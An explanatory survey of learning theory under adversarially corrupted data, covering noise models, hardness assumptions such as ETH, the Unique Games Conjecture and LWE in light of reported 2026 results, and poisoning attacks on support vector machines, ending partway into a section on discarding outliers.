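# The computational complexity of learning from adversarially corrupted data

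## What does it mean to learn efficiently from corrupted data?

Theoretical computer scientists who study learning from adversarially corrupted data want to know how much running time an algorithm needs to infer a rule from examples after an adversary has tampered with some of them. Security researchers call this tampering *poisoning* and distinguish it from evasion, in which an attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the inputs to a finished classifier. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, regard poisoning as a serious limit on practical machine learning because so many developers train on open datasets.

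The theory predates practical concern about corrupted data. Leslie Valiant defined the standard mathematical model of learning in 1984, and a year later he extended it to include an adversary who corrupts the data. Researchers have since largely worked out how much an adversary can reduce accuracy when the learner has unlimited computing time. It is much harder to determine what a learner can achieve in reasonable time, and for most learning problems the answer is still unknown.

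### The learning model

Valiant's model goes by the name *probably approximately correct* learning, or PAC learning. It has a domain X of possible inputs, an unknown probability distribution D over X, and a class C of candidate rules, each of which labels every point of X as +1 or −1. One rule in the class, the target c\*, gives the true labels. The learner receives n examples (x, c\*(x)), where each x is an independent draw from D, and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw:

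error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c\*(x)], with x drawn from D.

An algorithm PAC-learns the class C if, for every target in C and every distribution D, its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the two parameters with a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During a training period, the official searches every traveller and notes who was smuggling. Afterwards, the official must judge by appearance alone. If being right 80% of the time is good enough, ε is 0.2. No method can guarantee an adequate rule, because the travellers seen in training might be unrepresentative. An official who wants to be 98% sure of finding an adequate rule sets δ to 0.02.

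With clean data and a finite class of N rules, the official needs few travellers. A rule with error above ε agrees with all m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). So with m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples, the chance that any bad rule in the class agrees with all of them is less than δ. For a million rules, that comes to 89 travellers. For infinite classes, ln N is replaced by the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, since they can label three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways but cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points. A class is PAC-learnable from a finite sample exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

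The definitions so far don't limit running time. A learner is *efficient* if its running time is polynomial in the dimension of the data, 1/ε and 1/δ. Two further distinctions matter throughout the subject. A *distribution-free* learner must work for every D, while a *fixed-distribution* learner may specialise to a single known distribution. A *proper* learner must output a rule from the class C, while an *improper* learner may output any rule that predicts well and is quick to evaluate.

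### Halfspaces and support vector machines

Most of the attention has gone to *halfspaces*, or linear classifiers. A halfspace with weight vector w and threshold θ labels a point x as +1 if w·x ≥ θ and −1 otherwise, so a hyperplane separates the two labels. In d dimensions, halfspaces have VC dimension d + 1. If some halfspace fits all the examples, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) note in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that researchers have long known how to learn halfspaces, among other classes, efficiently from such consistent data.

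Usually many hyperplanes fit the data. A *support vector machine*, or SVM, picks the one with the widest empty band between the two classes; the width of the band is the *margin*. If one scales w so that the nearest points satisfy y(w·x − θ) = 1, where y is the label, the margin equals 2/‖w‖. Training minimises ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x − θ) ≥ 1 for every example, a convex problem with fast algorithms.

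When no hyperplane separates the classes, this *hard-margin* problem has no solution. The *soft-margin* version, which Cortes and Vapnik introduced in 1995, lets points violate the band at a price, the *hinge loss*:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x − θ)).

The hinge loss is 0 for a point on the correct side and outside the band and 1 for a point exactly on the hyperplane, and it grows linearly with distance on the wrong side. The algorithm minimises ‖w‖² plus a constant times the total hinge loss. This objective is also convex, but because the loss is unbounded, a single planted point can have a large influence. A planted point with y(w·x − θ) = −99 has a loss of 100, as much as a hundred honest examples lying on the hyperplane, and the attacker can place it even farther out. Counting each mistake as 1 would limit the influence of each point, but the objective would no longer be convex.

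### What the adversary may do

Theorists have modelled corruption in several ways, all of which use a noise rate η. Suppose the customs official has 1,000 training examples and η is 5%, so roughly 50 of them can be corrupted. Suppose also that 40 of the 1,000 travellers came by the night ferry, that all 40 were smugglers, and that nothing else in the data indicates how to treat night-ferry passengers.

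**Random classification noise** is the mildest model. Each label flips independently with probability η < 1/2, and the travellers themselves are unchanged. At 5% noise, about two of the 40 ferry passengers get the wrong label, and the majority label, 38 to 2, is still correct. Angluin and Laird, who introduced the model, observed that a rule with true error d disagrees with a noisy example with probability η + d(1 − 2η). At the same noise rate, the target disagrees with about 5% of the data, and a rule with 10% error disagrees with about 14%. The noise shrinks the differences between the rules' disagreement rates but preserves their order, so with enough examples the learner can reach any desired accuracy.

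Under **Massart noise** the adversary picks a separate flipping probability η(x) for each point, never above η. It might leave every daytime traveller's label alone and flip the ferry passengers' labels at the full 5%. The total noise is no greater than before, but it is uneven, and the learner cannot simply subtract it without knowing how it varies. The cap has to hold at every point, not just on average. Angluin and Laird, discussing an earlier model of Vapnik's with varying rates, give an example with two points, a and b, drawn with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The target labels both positive, and the labels flip with probability 0.6 at a and 0.48 at b. The average noise is 49.2%, which is below one half. But a rule that labels a negative and b positive disagrees with only 47.2% of the data, so it fits the data better than the target does.

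An **agnostic** adversary can concentrate its errors on one group. It chooses a labelling function f that differs from the target on at most an η share of the distribution, and the learner sees examples with f's labels. Night-ferry passengers make up 4% of all travellers, so the adversary can mislabel all 40 of them and still make about ten other errors. Agnostic learning is usually described without an adversary, as the task of doing almost as well as the best rule in the class with no assumptions about the labels.

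In Valiant's 1985 model of **malicious noise**, each example is independently selected with probability η, and the adversary replaces each selected example with any point and any label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li give this adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm's internal state, but it cannot choose which examples to replace. About 38 genuine ferry passengers therefore remain, correctly labelled, but the adversary can outnumber them by filling its 50 places with fictitious ferry passengers labelled innocent.

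The strongest model is **nasty noise**, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999). The adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace. Its only constraint is that the number of replacements follows the same binomial distribution that independent coin flips would give. It can delete all 40 ferry passengers, so the official never learns that the ferry exists, and put 50 invented examples wherever they do the most harm.

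These adversaries are only roughly in order of increasing strength. A malicious adversary can invent examples but can't choose which ones to corrupt, while the reverse is true of an agnostic adversary. The nasty adversary can do both, and how much this extra power hurts an efficient learner depends on whether the learner knows the distribution.

### How much error the corruption forces

A learner with unlimited time can check every rule in the class and output the one that agrees with the most examples, a method known as *agreement maximisation* or empirical risk minimisation. On the sample of 1,000, the target rule disagrees with at most the 50 corrupted examples, so the chosen rule also disagrees with at most 50.

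Under malicious noise, the 950 untouched examples are a random sample from D. The winner errs on at most 50 of them, which is 50/950, or 5.26%, and in general η/(1 − η). Under nasty noise, the untouched examples are no longer a random sample, because the adversary chose which examples to remove. The winner might err on 50 of the untouched examples and also on all 50 that the adversary removed, which makes 100 errors on the original 1,000, or 2η. With enough examples relative to the VC dimension, these error rates are close to the true error.

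No learner that outputs a deterministic rule can improve on either figure. Kearns and Li proved this for malicious noise with an argument that, in simplified form, needs only two rules that disagree at a single point x\*. Let x\* have probability 5.26%. About 50 of the 950 clean examples fall on x\*, with the correct label, and the adversary uses all 50 of its corrupted examples to add copies of x\* with the opposite label. The learner then sees the two labels at x\* about equally often, whichever rule is the target. Any label it chooses for x\* is wrong for one of the two targets, giving an error of 5.26%. Kearns and Li offer the rule of thumb that 90% accuracy requires fewer than about 10% of the examples to be corrupted. By contrast, random classification noise is tolerable at any rate below one half.

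Bshouty and colleagues obtained the limit of 2η for nasty noise in a similar way. Now x\* can have probability 10%, because the adversary turns 50 of its 100 examples around and does not have to match all 100 with new ones. This attack touches only labels, so it is open to the agnostic adversary as well, who can therefore also force an error of 2η against the clean target. (Results on agnostic learning often measure error against the corrupted labels instead, and by that measure agreement maximisation comes arbitrarily close to η, which is as good as one could ask.)

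The restriction to deterministic rules matters because a rule that tosses a coin at x\* is wrong there half the time under either target, which halves the damage in both attacks. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) determined what such randomised rules can achieve in general and settled a question about malicious noise that had been open since 1999.

| Corruption model | Best deterministic rule | At η = 5% | Best randomised rule | At η = 5% |
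|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic labels, measured against the clean target | 2η | 10% | η | 5% |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 5.26% | η/(2(1 − η)) | 2.63% |
| Nasty noise, distribution unknown | 2η | 10% | 1.5η | 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, distribution known | 2η | 10% | η | 5% |

Randomness helps only when individual points, like x\*, have high probability. When no point does, Blanc can convert the randomised rule into a deterministic one with about the same error.

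### Why running time is the obstacle

These limits are all of order η, and agreement maximisation reaches that order for every class of finite VC dimension, with a polynomial number of examples. Statistically, then, an adversary adds an error proportional to the noise rate but never makes a learnable class unlearnable. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that they study only efficient algorithms because, without a limit on running time, the same classes are learnable with malicious or nasty noise as with none.

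The difficulty is computing which halfspace agrees with the most examples. Halfspaces can label 1,000 points in the plane in about a million different ways, which a computer can check one by one. In ten dimensions the number is about 5 × 10²³, and in a hundred dimensions about 10¹⁴⁰. A cleverer search is unlikely to help in general, because the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Feldman and colleagues proved the much stronger result that even when a simple conjunction of yes-or-no attributes agrees with 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with 51%, where guessing gives 50%. Blanc's learners have the same limitation. The one for malicious noise calls an agreement-maximisation subroutine about 1/ε times, and it is efficient only where that subroutine is.

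Some classes are still easy to learn. A symmetric function of n bits depends only on how many of the bits are 1, so a table with n + 1 entries describes it completely. Kearns and Li fill in each entry by majority vote among the examples with that number of 1s. This method tolerates a malicious noise rate proportional to ε, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

Kearns and Li also found a crude method that works for any class with an efficient noise-free learner. If that learner needs s examples, the method runs it repeatedly on fresh samples until at least one sample is likely to have been free of corruption, then picks the hypothesis that does best on test data. This takes polynomial time as long as the noise rate is of order (ln s)/s. For s = 1,000 that is about 0.7%, and roughly one sample in a thousand is clean. The tolerable rate shrinks as the problem grows. For conjunctions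 of n attributes it is about (ε/n) ln(n/ε), far below ε/(1 + ε), the upper limit even with unlimited computation. Kearns and Li gave evidence that part of this gap is unavoidable. They showed that a proper learner for conjunctions that came near the optimal rate would also yield a better approximation algorithm for set cover, a classic NP-hard problem, than any then known.

### Fitting the sample and predicting new cases

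Fitting halfspaces to corrupted data is NP-hard, but this does not imply that learning them from such data is NP-hard, because the two tasks differ.

In an *optimisation* problem, the algorithm must find the best fit to the dataset it is given, and a hardness proof may use any dataset, however contrived. In a *learning* problem, the algorithm is judged by its error on fresh, clean examples from D. Kearns and Li explicitly do not ask the learner to "fit the noise". A rule that fits the dataset better may have a higher error on clean examples. In the malicious version of the customs example, the target agrees with 950 of the 1,000 examples. A rule that waves all ferry passengers through agrees with 962, since it errs only on the 38 genuine ones, but it misclassifies 4% of future travellers. The trimmed formulation of SVM training, in which the algorithm also chooses which points to discard,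 is an optimisation problem in this sense because its score is the margin among the points it keeps, not the error on the clean distribution.

Fitting the data well is therefore enough to achieve low error, up to the limits above, but there may be other ways. The clearest example comes from Angluin and Laird, who proved that minimising disagreements is NP-complete even for conjunctions of unnegated variables. They reduce from vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether some c vertices of a graph touch all its edges. The reduction turns each vertex into one positive example and each edge into a negative example repeated n + 1 times, where n is the number of vertices. A conjunction with at most c disagreements then exists exactly when some c vertices touch all the edges.

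Yet the same paper gives an efficient algorithm that learns these conjunctions under random classification noise. It also learns the larger class of k-CNF formulas, which are conjunctions of clauses with at most k literals each. The algorithm tests clauses one at a time instead of comparing whole formulas, and there are at most (2n + 1)^k clauses. Among the examples that violate a clause of the target, a label is positive only if it was flipped, so about a fraction η of the labels are positive. The fraction is noticeably higher for a clause that would do harm if included, and the algorithm discards that clause. The remaining formula may not be the best fit to the sample, but with high probability its error is at most ε, which is all that learning requires. This does not contradict the hardness proof, because the algorithm depends on labels that come from a target with independent flips, and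 the labels in the vertex-cover dataset do not.

Agnostic learning closes that loophole because it allows any labels. If a proper learner runs on the uniform distribution over a hard dataset of n examples, with ε below 1/n, it must return a rule from the class with the best possible agreement with the dataset. As Feldman and colleagues note, fitting and learning are equivalent for proper agnostic learning, so NP-hardness carries over from fitting to learning.

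Even this hardness result does not apply to an improper learner, which may output a rule outside the class. As Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) explain in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, the usual reduction shows that it is hard to tell whether any rule in the class fits a given sample. An improper learner can fit the sample even when no rule in the class does, so its success does not show that such a rule exists. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao had already shown that many standard ways of deriving hardness of improper learning from NP-hardness cannot work unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few complexity theorists expect.

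The distinction between proper and improper learning matters even for a class only slightly richer than halfspaces. Properly learning the intersection of two halfspaces is NP-hard, even if the learner may answer with an intersection of any constant number of halfspaces. For improper learners, according to *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024), no polynomial-time algorithm was known for general distributions, nor was there any evidence that none exists. Such evidence does exist for agnostic learning of single halfspaces, but it rests on foundations other than NP-hardness. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022), for example, bases its proof on the presumed difficulty of certain lattice problems from cryptography.

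## What counts as evidence that a learning problem is hard?

Nobody has proved unconditionally that learning halfspaces from corrupted data takes more than polynomial time. Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, because if P equalled NP, a computer could find the halfspace with the highest agreement in polynomial time, which is all a learner needs. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that theorists rely on assumptions because they lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds. He counted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture among the assumptions that nobody could be completely confident about, though he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon. By 2026, the hypothesis had been disproved and the conjecture had been proved.

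Researchers argue that a learning problem is hard either by showing that a fast learner would yield a fast algorithm for another problem they already believe is hard, or by proving that a broad family of learning algorithms fails.

### What a reduction shows

A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B, so that the answer to the second gives the answer to the first. For example, Angluin and Laird reduced vertex cover to fitting conjunctions, so anyone who could fit conjunctions quickly could also solve vertex cover quickly.

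Reductions also transfer running times, in a way that depends on the size of their output. Suppose A takes 2^n steps on inputs of size n, and the reduction produces instances of B of size N = n². Then B takes about 2^√N steps, which is still large but much less than 2^N.

To rule out learners that find only roughly good answers, a reduction has to create a *gap* between two kinds of instance, such as the gap between 99% and 51% agreement in Feldman and colleagues' result. Even a learner that does only slightly better than guessing could then tell the two kinds apart.

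### P versus NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. The standard hard problem in NP is *satisfiability*, or SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. In 3-SAT the formula is a list of clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations, and the assignment must satisfy every clause.

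Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for believing that P differs from NP. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for SAT and failed. The second is that a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, since all of them reduce to SAT. Gasarch finds the second more compelling, though neither is a proof.

In learning theory, this assumption mostly supports results about fitting a given sample and about proper learners. It also doesn't show how far beyond polynomial the running time must be, since both n^(log n) and 2^n are consistent with it. P versus NP remains open. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science, but Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being settled.

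### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Proving a specific lower bound on running time requires a more precise assumption. Under the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Compared with trying all 2^n assignments, a faster algorithm could then only reduce the constant in the exponent.

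Researchers also use two stronger versions of ETH. Under *Gap-ETH*, exponential time is needed even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − δ of the clauses, for some constant δ. Under the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH), no algorithm does substantially better than 2^n time as clauses grow longer. ETH supports lower bounds on the exponent in a learner's running time, as in a result on principal component analysis with outliers. Gap-ETH supports such bounds even for learners that need only approximate the best rule, for instance on how running time must grow as the margin shrinks.

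On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that decides satisfiability, for clauses of any fixed length, in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than cn for every c > 0, so ETH is false. SETH and Gap-ETH both imply ETH, and they fall with it. For Gap-ETH one can see this directly: an algorithm that solves 3-SAT exactly can certainly tell satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable.

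A slightly weaker bound, still enough for the refutation, has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reached the same conclusion independently. According to its paper *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Simpler proofs followed. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have a self-contained 18-page proof.

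The saving is extremely small. If one ignores the constant hidden in the O, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, a number with 78 digits. The real algorithm starts to help only at much larger n. Using the paper's own parameters, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the stated running time is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The version in the paper's main text is exhaustive search below 2^(10^10) variables. No computer could store an input large enough for either version to do anything other than exhaustive search.

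Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, points out that the failure of ETH does not make the results derived from it false. A reduction from 3-SAT to a learning problem turns a fast learner into a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but it does not turn a faster 3-SAT algorithm into a learner. That would require reducing the learning problem to 3-SAT without adding many variables, and for many problems in NP nobody knows how. Fortnow's examples are Subset Sum and the Travelling Salesman Problem, where the known reductions to 3-SAT create too many variables for the new 3-SAT algorithm to help.

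The theorems have nevertheless lost their support, and some will be easier to repair than others. For example, suppose a reduction turns a formula with n variables into a dataset of size N = 2^√n. Under ETH, the learning problem takes at least N^(c log N) steps. A weaker assumption, which the new algorithm is far from refuting, is that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^0.9) steps. Under that assumption, the same reduction gives a bound of N^((log N)^0.8), which is smaller but still more than polynomial. Weaker assumptions of this kind can often repair a result that used ETH only to rule out polynomial time, but not one that used ETH to show that an algorithm's exponent is exactly right.

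### Unique games and small-set expansion

A *unique game* is a system of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of either variable in a pair determines the value of the other. One such constraint is x − y = 3 (mod 7). If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, it is easy to find one by guessing the value of one variable, working out the values of its neighbours, then the values of their neighbours, and so on. This method fails if even a small fraction of the equations are wrong, because a single wrong equation introduces an error into every value derived from it.

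Subhash Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture*, proposed in 2002, states that for any small ε and δ, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which none satisfies more than δ, provided the variables can take enough values. This gap is useful for proving that even crude approximation is hard. In 2011 Diakonikolas, O'Donnell, Servedio and Wu applied the conjecture to *polynomial threshold functions*, which generalise halfspaces by using the sign of a polynomial instead of a linear function. They showed that, if the conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a function of a given fixed degree that fits noticeably more than half the examples, even when some function of that degree fits nearly all of them.

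OpenAI's release of October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* comes with a Lean certificate. The abstract, reproduced in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), describes a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games for every fixed ε and δ below one half. Because reductions can be chained, any earlier reduction from unique games to a learning problem now gives a reduction from 3-SAT to that problem. The theorem on polynomial threshold functions, for example, now depends only on P differing from NP.

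The proof does not do the same for the *Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis* of Raghavendra and Steurer. The expansion of a set of vertices in a graph is the share of its edges that lead out of the set. Under the hypothesis, for every η there is a δ such that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some set of at most a fraction δ of the vertices has expansion at most η from graphs in which every set that small has expansion at least 1 − η. Hardt and Moitra used the hypothesis in 2013 to study data in which some points lie in an unknown subspace and the rest are outliers. They gave an efficient algorithm that finds a d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space if it contains more than a fraction d/n of the points, and showed that finding a subspace that contains a smaller fraction is as hard as small-set expansion.

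Raghavendra and Steurer proved that their hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture. Nobody has proved the converse, so the truth of the conjecture doesn't establish the hypothesis. Establishing the hypothesis too would require showing that unique games are hard on graphs in which small sets expand. No title in Fortnow's list of the October results refers to small-set expansion. Hardt and Moitra's lower bound and the others that depend on the hypothesis therefore remain conditional.

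### One-way functions and learning with errors

NP-hardness rarely rules out improper learners, so theorists usually start from a problem that is hard on average. Most of these problems come from cryptography.

The weakest cryptographic assumption is that *one-way functions* exist. These are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert them on more than a negligible share of random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the traditional candidate. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build *pseudorandom functions*, whose outputs no efficient observer without the key can distinguish from coin tosses. If a class of rules contains such functions, no efficient learner can predict their labels, whatever form its hypothesis takes, because a learner that succeeded could be used to distinguish the outputs from coin tosses. A single halfspace is too simple to be a pseudorandom function,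 so results about halfspaces need a more specific assumption.

That is usually *learning with errors*, or LWE, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. There is a secret vector s of n integers modulo q. Each example consists of a random vector a and the number

b = a·s + e (mod q),

where e is a small random error. With q = 97, s = (5, 20) and a = (30, 11), the product is 370, which leaves 79 modulo 97, and an error of 1 makes b = 80. Without the errors, about n examples would determine s by ordinary elimination. With them, every combination of equations also combines their errors, and after a few rounds the errors swamp the signal. The LWE assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find s, or even tell the values of b from uniformly random numbers.

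The examples already have the form of training data, with a as the point and b as the source of the label. If a learner does better than guessing on fresh examples, the values of b cannot be random, whatever form its hypothesis takes. Regev also showed that an algorithm for LWE would give a quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in any *lattice*, a regular grid of points in n dimensions. So random instances of LWE are hard if the worst instances of the lattice problem are hard for quantum computers.

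LWE supports the lower bounds for learning halfspaces with adversarial label noise. A version with real-valued data, called continuous LWE, also supports lower bounds for unsupervised learning. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) proves that if no polynomial-time algorithm solves LWE, then none can estimate the density of a mixture of n^ε Gaussians in n dimensions, for any constant ε > 0. Earlier hardness proofs required at least √n Gaussians.

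### What the lattice findings of 2026 change

Post-quantum encryption standards also rely on LWE, and several attacks appeared in the last months of 2026. Most exploit special structure. In the *ring* version of LWE, a single random vector generates a block of n equations. Each equation has the previous one's coefficients shifted by one place, and the coefficient that wraps around changes sign. *Module* LWE combines several such blocks. Cryptographers like this structure because it makes keys shorter.

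On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of ring and module LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, some of whose members Anthropic had briefed, analysed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of blocks, the algorithm runs in time n^O(log n), where n is the size of each block. This is far less than anyone expected, though for the smallest parameters in the current standards the attack would still take well over 2^1000 quantum operations. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that ring and module LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but that generic LWE apparently remained unbroken.

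Learning theorists use the generic version because they have no keys to shorten and because the learning model requires independent examples, which the shifted copies are not. According to CIRG, Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. Some of its other findings strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Regev's link to worst-case lattice problems, which depends on those problems being hard for quantum computers, is therefore no weaker than before.

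Another attack starts from the refutation of ETH. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's prompting, considers ring LWE with a secret made of 0s and 1s. The attack encodes a ring sample as a network of logical constraints, then applies the method behind the new 3-SAT algorithm. If W is the number of values an error can take, the running time is slightly subexponential in n as long as log W grows more slowly than √log n. The note assumes the underlying theorem instead of proving it, and the attack is impractical because it would become useful only at astronomical sizes. The ring structure matters here too, since one ring sample holds n equations but only n independent coefficients. Smart also lists extensions to unstructured LWE under further hypotheses.

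The result closest to learning theory attracted much less attention. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) gives a classical algorithm for unstructured LWE that runs in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). It works when the modulus is polynomial in n and the errors are smaller than any power of n, or when the errors are polynomial and the modulus is somewhat larger. This disproves the assumption that these versions of LWE take 2^(cn) steps. But learning theorists typically assume only that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, or none that runs in time 2^(n^c) for a constant c below 1, and Hu's algorithm is too slow to contradict either assumption.

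Anthropic and OpenAI also announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in other cryptography. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. They don't threaten results that assume only that one-way functions exist, because such results don't depend on any particular cipher.

### Lower bounds against restricted algorithms

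For many problems, nobody has found a reduction from any of these assumptions. Researchers instead prove that particular kinds of algorithm fail. These proofs need no unproved assumption, but they don't rule out other kinds of algorithm.

A *statistical query* algorithm chooses a function of a point and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution to within a tolerance τ. It has no access to individual examples. Estimating such an average from data takes about 1/τ² examples. Michael Kearns introduced the model in 1993 because such algorithms tolerate random classification noise, which shrinks the relevant averages by a predictable factor. Angluin and Laird's clause-by-clause method is a statistical query algorithm, since it uses only frequencies. Most standard learning algorithms, or close variants of them, also fit the model.

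*Parity* functions show both the strength of these bounds and their limits. A parity function labels an n-bit input by whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly random. For any one query, therefore, at most 1/τ² of the 2^n parity functions give an answer more than τ away from the answer for coin-toss labels. With n = 100 and τ = 0.01, each query can rule out at most 10,000 of about 10³⁰ possibilities, so the algorithm needs around 10²⁶ queries.

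Yet parity is easy to learn from clean data. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknowns, which record whether each bit belongs to the subset. Slightly more than 100 examples determine the answer, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about a million steps. The statistical query bound is correct, but it doesn't apply to elimination, which combines individual examples exactly instead of working with averages.

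When labels are noisy, this method works only on small problems. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a set of 100 examples is entirely clean about once in 38,000 tries, which a computer can manage, but a set of 1,000 is clean only about once in 10⁴⁶ tries. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parity, which is essentially LWE with q = 2, and cryptographers assume that none exists. Statistical query bounds can mislead even when the data are noisy. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found an algorithm for noisy parity that takes time 2^O(n/log n). If the secret subset lies within the first log n · log log n bits, their algorithm runs in polynomial time, while statistical query algorithms still need more than polynomial time.

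Researchers have a similar test for problems of detecting hidden structure in random data. It uses polynomials in the entries of the dataset. In a graph, for example, the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3. For each polynomial, researchers take the difference between its average on structured data and its average on pure noise, and divide by its standard deviation on the noise. If this ratio stays small for every polynomial of degree up to a little more than log n, *low-degree* algorithms fail. These algorithms include good approximations to many methods based on eigenvalues. Brennan and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild conditions, low-degree and statistical query algorithms have almost the same power, so lower bounds against both should not count as two independent pieces of evidence that a problem is hard.

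The *sum-of-squares* method is a more powerful family of algorithms. It searches for proofs that a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. For example, x² + 2x + 2 = 0 has none because the left side equals (x + 1)² + 1, which is always positive. For systems in n variables, the method searches for proofs up to a chosen degree d by solving a convex problem of size about n^d. A lower bound shows that no low-degree proof exists. Parity is again an exception. Grigoriev proved in 2001 that the method needs a degree proportional to n to refute contradictory random systems of parity equations with three variables per equation, though Gaussian elimination finds the contradiction quickly.

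Gaussian elimination is so sensitive to noise that many researchers treated it as a special case. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins formulated a *low-degree conjecture* that excludes it: if polynomials of degree D fail on a sufficiently symmetric problem with a little noise added to the data, then no algorithm runs much faster than n^D. Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari disproved the conjecture in 2025. They constructed a symmetric problem on which polynomials fail up to a degree of nearly n, so the conjecture implies that solving the noisy version takes almost exponential time. They solved it in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), using methods for decoding error-correcting codes, which recover an algebraic structure despite many errors. Low-degree polynomials also fail on another problem, which can be solved by computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, but that problem does not meet Hopkins's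 conditions because the entries of its noise data are not independent.

These counterexamples are artificial, and for problems without hidden algebraic structure the bounds have been a good guide to hardness. In 2017 Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved a statistical query lower bound for learning mixtures of Gaussians, before any reduction from a standard assumption was available. A few years later, reductions from lattice problems, beginning with *Continuous LWE* (2020), confirmed that no efficient algorithm can learn mixtures with many components if the lattice problems are hard.

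## Is it hard to train a support vector machine when some training points were planted?

The hinge loss puts no limit on the influence of one point, so a single planted example can make a soft-margin SVM substantially less accurate. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how an attacker can find a damaging position for that example. The attacker copies a training point, flips its label and moves it in small steps. After each step, the attacker retrains the SVM and uses the equations that the optimal hyperplane satisfies to find the small move that would most increase the hinge loss on a separate validation set. The validation loss is not a convex function of the planted point's position, so this procedure finds a local maximum, which may not be the most damaging position.

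Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they show, one planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. For the pair 7 and 1, the planted image began as a 7 labelled as a 1, and the attack straightened its lower stroke until it looked more like a 1. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less harm. The attacker had large advantages, including knowing the whole training set and controlling the planted image's label. Biggio and colleagues call knowing the whole training set generally unrealistic, though an attacker could use similar data. They also point out that a spammer can send any message but can't choose how its recipients label it.

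### Letting the learner discard points

An obvious defence is to let the training algorithm discard points. If the attacker planted at most z of the n points, some set of n − z points is clean. Ding and colleagues therefore define *SVM with outliers* as the problem of choosing the n − z points that give the widest margin between the two classes.

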